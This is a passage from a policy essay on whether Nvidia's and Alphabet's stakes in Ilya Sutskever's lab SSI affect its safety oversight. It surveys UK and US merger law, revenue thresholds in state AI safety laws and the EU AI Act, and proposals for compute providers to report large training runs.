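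When customers expose a fault in public, other labs can check their own models for it and regulators can ask questions. If Nvidia rejected a lab's research as unsafe and kept its reasons confidential, other investors might assume the research had failed. The lab could look for money elsewhere, and nobody outside the two companies would learn about the danger.

Supplier-investors may therefore be able to discipline a lab, and their wide exposure to the industry gives them some reason to. There is no public evidence that either of SSI's supplier-investors has done so over safety.

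### Whether suppliers restore neither

A patient minority investor may want only a good return and steady sales. Exame (2026) emphasises facts that fit this view, though it doesn't argue for it. Nvidia saw SSI's secret research and liked it enough to invest in a company that promised no launch in the near future. An investor that wanted a product soon could have found many labs closer to having one.

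Nvidia's stake in SSI is small relative to Nvidia's revenue, so the company can easily wait years for a return. The shares might eventually be worth many times what Nvidia paid. Pressing Sutskever to sell an ordinary chatbot could ruin that chance, because SSI would be entering a crowded market with a very small staff. Nvidia also has little reason to employ people to check SSI's safety work if it sees the stake as one small bet among many.

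Exame also pointed out that SSI had become one of the few companies backed by both rival chip suppliers. The two probably disagree about whose hardware SSI should use. Neither could easily impose a release date or a new safety procedure if the other told SSI to ignore it. Having both as backers would help SSI less if it came to depend on Nvidia for nearly all its compute.

The public record fits this position better than the other two, because it contains no confirmed case of Nvidia or Alphabet demanding a product or a safety measure from SSI. But this is weak support, since such demands would normally stay private and the record so far would probably look the same even if a supplier had already pressed SSI hard.

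An investor's patience can also end. Google gave DeepMind nine years before a competitor's product threatened its main business. A chip company that begins with a minority stake may also later want more. In autumn 2026, thezvi's *AI #190* listed the news that Nvidia was to buy Reflection, another AI lab. An owner can set a lab's priorities in ways that a minority shareholder can't, so Nvidia's behaviour at Reflection could be evidence of what it wants from labs when it is free to choose.

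If suppliers restore neither effect of customer pressure, the founders may well keep their promise to insulate SSI from commercial pressure, even with the suppliers' money. SSI would then have far more compute but no more outside scrutiny than before. Its safety would depend mainly on its own staff and any venture investors who wanted to examine it closely.

### What Sutskever said before and after the deal

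Sutskever's public statements are the best available evidence about whether SSI's plans changed. In the November interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers", and that he did not believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

Sutskever soon qualified this, writing on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to a 28 November update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

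Eight months later, SSI announced Nvidia's investment and said its research was "worth scaling". Dina quotes Sutskever saying it was "time to scale that SSI", and a post in which his co-founder Daniel Levy wrote that deep learning happens when a small, talented team "operates a big computer". A reader who remembered only the November headlines might conclude that Nvidia's money had changed SSI's view.

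Supplier influence could easily explain the change. Nvidia gains from larger training runs, and SSI may have grown more enthusiastic about them once an investor offered to pay for them. Managers might not notice this shift. If a company has $5 billion to spend on chips, its researchers will start to think about what they could do with that many chips, and projects that need only a few may seem less exciting.

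But the statements also fit a plan that SSI could have made alone. In November, Sutskever had discussed how much compute it takes to prove an idea, which may be far less than it takes to build the best possible system. His examples were AlexNet and the transformer. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition program he helped create, used two GPUs. The first experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. He said that SSI had enough compute to convince itself "and anyone else" that its ideas were correct. He also agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the transformer had become famous only after people tested it with more and more compute.

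On this reading, SSI tested its ideas cheaply, became convinced that one worked and then looked for a bigger computer, as Sutskever had described. Nvidia may have been the outsider it had to convince. SSI says it has a new method, whereas critics of scaling usually object to enlarging an existing one.

The July announcement can't settle whether SSI is acting under supplier influence or on its own plan, because SSI would probably have called its research worth scaling either way. Suppose an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, and puts the probability of such a statement at 80 per cent under supplier influence and 70 per cent under an independent plan. The announcement should then raise the observer's probability of supplier influence only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

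Sutskever's views on release had also begun to change before the July deal. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe". He liked the idea of staying out of daily market competition, but said SSI might change course because the work might take too long and because he saw value in letting people see the most powerful AI out in the world. He argued that reading an essay about AI can't have the same effect as watching the AI work.

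Later in the interview he was more definite. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and he warned that this might affect SSI's plans. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he expected it to release the system gradually. He did not yet know how SSI would make money, but said the answer would reveal itself in time.

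These remarks make it harder to tell whether an early release by SSI would be a result of Nvidia's pressure. According to 机器之心, Gavin Baker had predicted a launch in August 2026, only weeks after Nvidia's investment became public. But Sutskever had already given his own reasons for showing people AI before it becomes extremely powerful, and SSI would probably have needed much longer than a few weeks to develop a model.

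The November interview records SSI's thinking after at least one supplier had become involved. Sutskever said that his views on release had changed over the past year, and Alphabet and Nvidia may already have been shareholders for much of that time. He said the change came from how hard it is to imagine future AI and did not mention investors, but a chief executive would be unlikely to say publicly that investors had influenced him.

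Dated internal plans would be much better evidence. An independent plan would be more likely if SSI's researchers had asked for ten times more compute before Nvidia offered to invest, and given scientific reasons for it, whereas supplier influence would be more likely if they had been content with small experiments until the offer arrived. The reported speed of the deal fits either account, because SSI may already have known exactly what it needed or may have changed its plans quickly because the offer was so large.

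## Which laws reach these deals, and proposals to make suppliers check the labs

Competition regulators can review a supplier's stake in a lab even if the supplier does not control the lab. AI safety laws apply to the lab, but many of the duties they impose begin only when the lab earns a lot of money or releases a model. Researchers have proposed that compute suppliers check on the labs they serve, but this is harder when a supplier owns part of the lab.

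### The UK test of material influence

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with a controlling interest in another has outright voting control. One with de facto control can determine the other's policy in practice, and one with material influence can affect that policy without determining it. Policy here means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, explained the lowest level of control, "material influence", in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). An investor may gain material influence through its votes, a seat on the board, or its role as a supplier. It may also do so because the company depends on its money, for example if the investor could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company dropped a plan.

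Officials may also consider whether a company would be less willing to pursue a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor. At least in principle, UK law therefore covers a lab that changes its plans without the investor asking it to. A regulator would still need evidence that the lab had done so, or would.

A compute contract can give a supplier material influence over a lab if it makes the lab dependent enough. The regulator said so in an earlier case about Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI lab. But according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, it found that Microsoft's agreements with Mistral were not significant enough to create that dependency.

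A review requires more than material influence. Until the end of 2024, the target also needed more than £70 million of UK turnover, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. Walker Morris' *What do the new UK merger control rules mean for your deals* notes that both companies had to supply that product or service. A lab that sells nothing has no turnover, and if it also gives nothing away, it has no share of supply.

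### Microsoft and OpenAI

The longest of the UK cases shows how a regulator can miss its chance. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Microsoft acknowledged it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later described possible levers Microsoft had over five critical inputs, whose names the CMA redacted.

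The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time it opened a case in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, the deadline for reviewing the original investment had passed. The CMA could then act only if Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had since become de facto control.

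Officials found that Microsoft's position as compute supplier gave it a high degree of influence over OpenAI. Its conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the reason isn't in the published text.

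OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors and other sources of compute. Officials considered Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. They noted that Microsoft had never used the right it had held under the 2019 and 2021 agreements to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit.

In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy and closed the case. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute, including the looser exclusivity terms of January 2025. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* points out that the inquiry took 15 months and that important terms of the partnership changed during that time. The formal stage began only the day before the decision, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger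 inquiry* (2023).

The companies had a commercial reason to change their terms, since OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was supplying. But a supplier under investigation could also reduce its influence over a lab just enough to avoid a finding of control. According to BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, the official in charge warned that the outcome was not a "clean bill of health" on competition. Critics linked the outcome to a changed political environment.

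### Inflection and Anthropic

The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, even though Microsoft did not buy the company. It reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that a team and its know-how are at the core of any business that develops AI models. Microsoft had also obtained a licence, so Inflection's former staff could continue their earlier plans at Microsoft.

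Inflection's chatbot was free, so the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) measured its share of supply by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. The CMA counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Together, Microsoft and Inflection had more than 25 per cent of UK visits, and Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points of that. A lab can therefore come within UK merger law by releasing a free product. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and put little competitive pressure on rivals.

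Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size tests for a UK merger investigation. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon had invested $4 billion and obtained rights to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence over Anthropic, but did not decide whether Amazon had that influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together supplied at least 25 per cent.

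The CMA's review of Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic ended at the earlier step, because the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also had other suppliers, sales channels and investors, so it did not depend on Google alone. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

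SSI would look less independent than Anthropic on this test. Nvidia has provided more than half of SSI's known funding and may soon supply most of its compute, which is closer to OpenAI's position in 2019. Some relevant facts are missing, such as whether SSI needs Nvidia's consent for any of its decisions, and the regulator would order the companies to provide them.

Secrecy can also delay a review. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter setting out Google's rights, but the CMA did not learn of those rights until April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment. The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. That period starts when the deal takes place or when the CMA learns the material facts, whichever is later, so companies that hide the terms do not necessarily escape a referral by waiting four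 months.

### A new UK threshold and a proposal to narrow the test

Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review some deals in which the target earns nothing. One company must have at least a 33 per cent share of supply in the UK and more than £350 million of UK turnover. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New Year, New UK Merger Control Thresholds* (2025), the target needs some connection with the UK but doesn't need turnover there, and the two companies need not compete. Lawmakers wanted to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one before it can become a rival.

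The UK connection can be slight. Bird & Bird's *New year, new merger control rules* gives the example of a company that has taken preparatory steps to supply UK consumers. Nvidia probably has the necessary share of AI chip sales, but SSI's known offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and it has announced no plans to supply anyone in the UK. Ineffable Intelligence, however, is based in London, so if a large supplier acquired material influence over it, the regulator could probably review the deal before the lab had any customers.

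In January 2026 the UK government proposed to limit the CMA's discretion over how it measures share of supply. The CMA can currently use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove the last option. The CMA might then have to argue that visits to a free chatbot count as a quantity. It could still use capacity or number of workers, and either could suit a lab with no sales.

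The government also wants a closed list of the factors that can show material influence. Davis Polk's *Major changes to UK merger control proposed* notes that the factors would stay the same and still leave the regulator wide discretion, so dependence on a supplier would probably still count. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* questioned the need for such large changes when the CMA was already intervening much less often. The consultation closed on 31 March, and ministers promised legislation when parliamentary time allows, according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*.

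### American merger law

Whether an investor must file with American regulators depends more on its voting rights and intentions than on how much the lab relies on it. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before it buys a large amount of voting shares, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. The basic threshold is a little over $130 million, far below Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment.

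The Act exempts an investor that will hold no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares and is buying them "solely for the purpose of investment". Under the FTC's rules, such an investor must not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Officials have long treated nominating a director, or competing with the company, as signs that an investor isn't passive. Buying non-voting shares does not require a filing.

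Nvidia could not have used this exemption if its stake in SSI carries votes and exceeds 10 per cent. With a smaller stake, it could have used the exemption only by staying out of SSI's basic decisions. Alphabet might find the exemption harder to claim because it develops competing models, though it is debatable whether a lab with no product counts as a competitor. Filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company made one.

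The Clayton Act of 1914 also bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless either corporation's competing sales are below a threshold, currently about $5 million a year. A lab without revenue has no sales, so an Alphabet executive could probably join SSI's board without breaking this rule. The same appointment might become illegal once SSI began selling a model.

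The same Act prohibits buying any part of another company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the buyer had to file. The most relevant precedent concerns a supplier that invested in its customer. Du Pont, which made paints and fabrics for cars, bought about 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. Its treasurer had recommended the purchase partly because it would secure General Motors' orders. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled the stake illegal because it had helped du Pont win most of General Motors' business in those products.

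The Court allowed the government to sue some thirty years after the purchase, whereas the CMA's chance to review Microsoft's 2019 investment expired within months. But General Motors bought a large share of all the paint and fabric that carmakers used, while SSI buys a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so SSI's orders alone could hardly shut out Nvidia's rivals. A case that combined Nvidia's stakes in many labs and cloud companies would be more plausible.

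### The Google search case and Nvidia's investments

The American government came closest to undoing a supplier's AI investments in its case against Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 the Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, which would have included its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it. The department dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry.

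Judge Amit Mehta's ruling that September did not require Google to sell any AI stake. It restricted exclusive deals to distribute Google's products, including the Gemini app. The case concerned search, so the judge did not have to decide whether a company may legally both supply a lab's compute and own part of it.

In December 2025, regulators cleared Nvidia's purchase of a $5 billion minority stake in Intel, another chip company. No competition authority is publicly known to have challenged Nvidia's investment in SSI. Officials may have seen no problem, may still be looking at it, or may never have received a filing.

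### AI safety laws and labs that sell nothing

Several American states have passed safety laws for developers of the largest models. Whether a developer faces the most demanding duties in these laws mostly depends on its revenue, while the European Union's law applies when a developer releases a model.

| Law | What triggers its main duties | Position of a lab with no revenue and no released model |
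|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million of annual revenue | Lighter duties only, if it trains a model that large |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A large model, and over $500 million of annual revenue | Outside the main duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million of revenue, for audits | No audit |
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Mostly exempt until release |

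A developer in California with revenue above the threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The second duty would be especially useful at a lab like SSI, where all use is internal, but SSI is exempt as long as it has no revenue.

Other parts of SB 53 apply to any developer that trains a large enough model. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish basic information about any such model it releases. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers. However, the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

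A lab without revenue could train a model using 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has trained a model that large.

An investor's revenue counts towards California's $500 million threshold only if the investor is an affiliate. The law defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. Alphabet's revenue clearly counts towards Google DeepMind's total. A minority stake in SSI would not normally amount to control, so Nvidia could earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without bringing SSI over the threshold. If Nvidia bought a lab outright, as it reportedly plans to do with Reflection, that lab would cross the threshold immediately.

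The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train the largest models. Many well-funded labs without customers could have met that test. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with one based on revenue.

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, but SB 315 requires them only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

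Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance. This makes sense for most start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to what a lab like SSI can afford. SSI has reportedly raised $7 billion to $8 billion, at least fourteen times the threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A threshold based on spending would fit these labs better, although a lab could reduce its reported spending by accepting discounted compute from an investor. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes.

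The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It applies when a company first supplies a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Research, testing and development before that point are generally exempt, so SSI could train a very powerful model in secret without taking on most of the Act's duties.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A lab that plans a European release may therefore have to notify the Commission before it finishes training. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so for a lab with no turnover it would be €15 million, which is small compared with its bill for chips.

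### Proposals for oversight by compute providers

A supplier of compute could notice a large training run that no customer or safety regulator would see. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. They described four roles:

- securing the data centres and the models stored in them;
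- keeping records that governments can use to see who is training large models;
- verifying who customers are and whether they are doing what they claim;
- enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off a customer's access to compute.

A provider could do much of this without reading a lab's code or data, by combining its own usage records with data on traffic between the chips. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks suggest a training run, while chips that answer separate requests produce a different traffic pattern. The provider can then estimate the total operations from the chips' speed and the length of the run.

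President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put part of this approach into practice. It required companies to tell the federal government if they were developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or if they owned very large computing clusters. The requirement applied whether or not a company had revenue or had released a model, so it could have covered SSI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

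The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 to require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report large training runs by foreigners. It did not finish the rule before the administration changed. Even if finished, the rule would not have covered an American lab renting chips for its own use.

California's legislature passed a broader version in SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train one of the largest models, ask whether they intended to train one, keep records and be able to shut down those customers' access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, which replaced it a year later, left these duties out.

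Suppliers already carry out some checks. American export controls and sanctions require them to consider who is buying advanced chips and where they will go, and cloud companies forbid certain uses in their terms of service. These checks can stop a prohibited buyer, but they do not show whether an American lab is training its models safely. SSI's suppliers are not known to have gone further.

### Where the supplier owns part of the lab

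A chip seller sees less of a training run than a cloud host does, unless the buyer shares usage data or installs monitoring software. SSI's move towards Nvidia's hardware could therefore make outside monitoring harder or easier, depending on whose data centre it uses.

A cloud company with no shares in SSI might be the best monitor, because it would see the training run and have less money at stake. But Nvidia has invested in several of the independent cloud companies that might host SSI, and they might hesitate to report a lab that their investor and chip supplier also partly owns. If SSI put the machines in its own data centre, no cloud company would see them.

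Suppliers also have reasons not to report a customer, and owning shares in that customer makes those reasons much stronger. Suppose a cloud host earns a 20 per cent margin on a lab's $80 million monthly bill. If it reported a dangerous training run and the government stopped the lab's work for three months, the host would lose up to $48 million of profit. If the host also owned a tenth of the lab, the whole lab was valued at $32 billion, and the news cut that value by 10 per cent, it would lose another $320 million on its shares.

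The host might still report the run if it expected to lose more from an accident and the restrictions that might follow than from reporting. But the loss from reporting would be immediate and almost certain, while the accident might never happen or might happen at another lab.

One remedy is to give the decision to compliance staff who don't sell chips or manage investments, and whose pay doesn't depend on either. Banks already use such staff to report suspicious payments by customers who bring them business, and American law forbids the bank to warn the customer. The arrangement can still fail if senior managers underfund the compliance department. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after neglecting its money laundering controls for years.

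It would be safer to require providers to report every run above a fixed number of operations, so that their staff would not have to decide whether an important investment looked dangerous. The reports would go to a government office, which would then question the lab. Officials could compare the provider's report with the lab's own and with Nvidia's delivery records, so a company that hid a run would need the others to hide it too. That check is weaker if shareholdings connect the provider, Nvidia and the lab.

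Automatic reports could miss a dangerous model if a lab split its work among several providers so that none saw a run above the threshold, or if a new method required less compute. A lab's plans could also reach competitors if a provider that develops its own models, such as Google, let its researchers see the reports.

Suppliers could instead write safety conditions into their contracts, for example by requiring an independent test before they deliver the next batch of chips. The lab would have a strong reason to comply, but the supplier would gain more power over it. When the CMA decided that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, it noted that none of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. A supplier that could veto a training run on safety grounds would have that kind of right, and might use it to delay a lab that competed with its own models or wanted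 to buy a rival's chips.

Leaving the test to an independent body would reduce this danger. The supplier would have to deliver the chips if the lab passed and withhold them if it failed, and could not change the standard by itself. But the lab and the supplier would still have to agree on who chose the tester, and a lab that badly needed chips might accept the supplier's choice.
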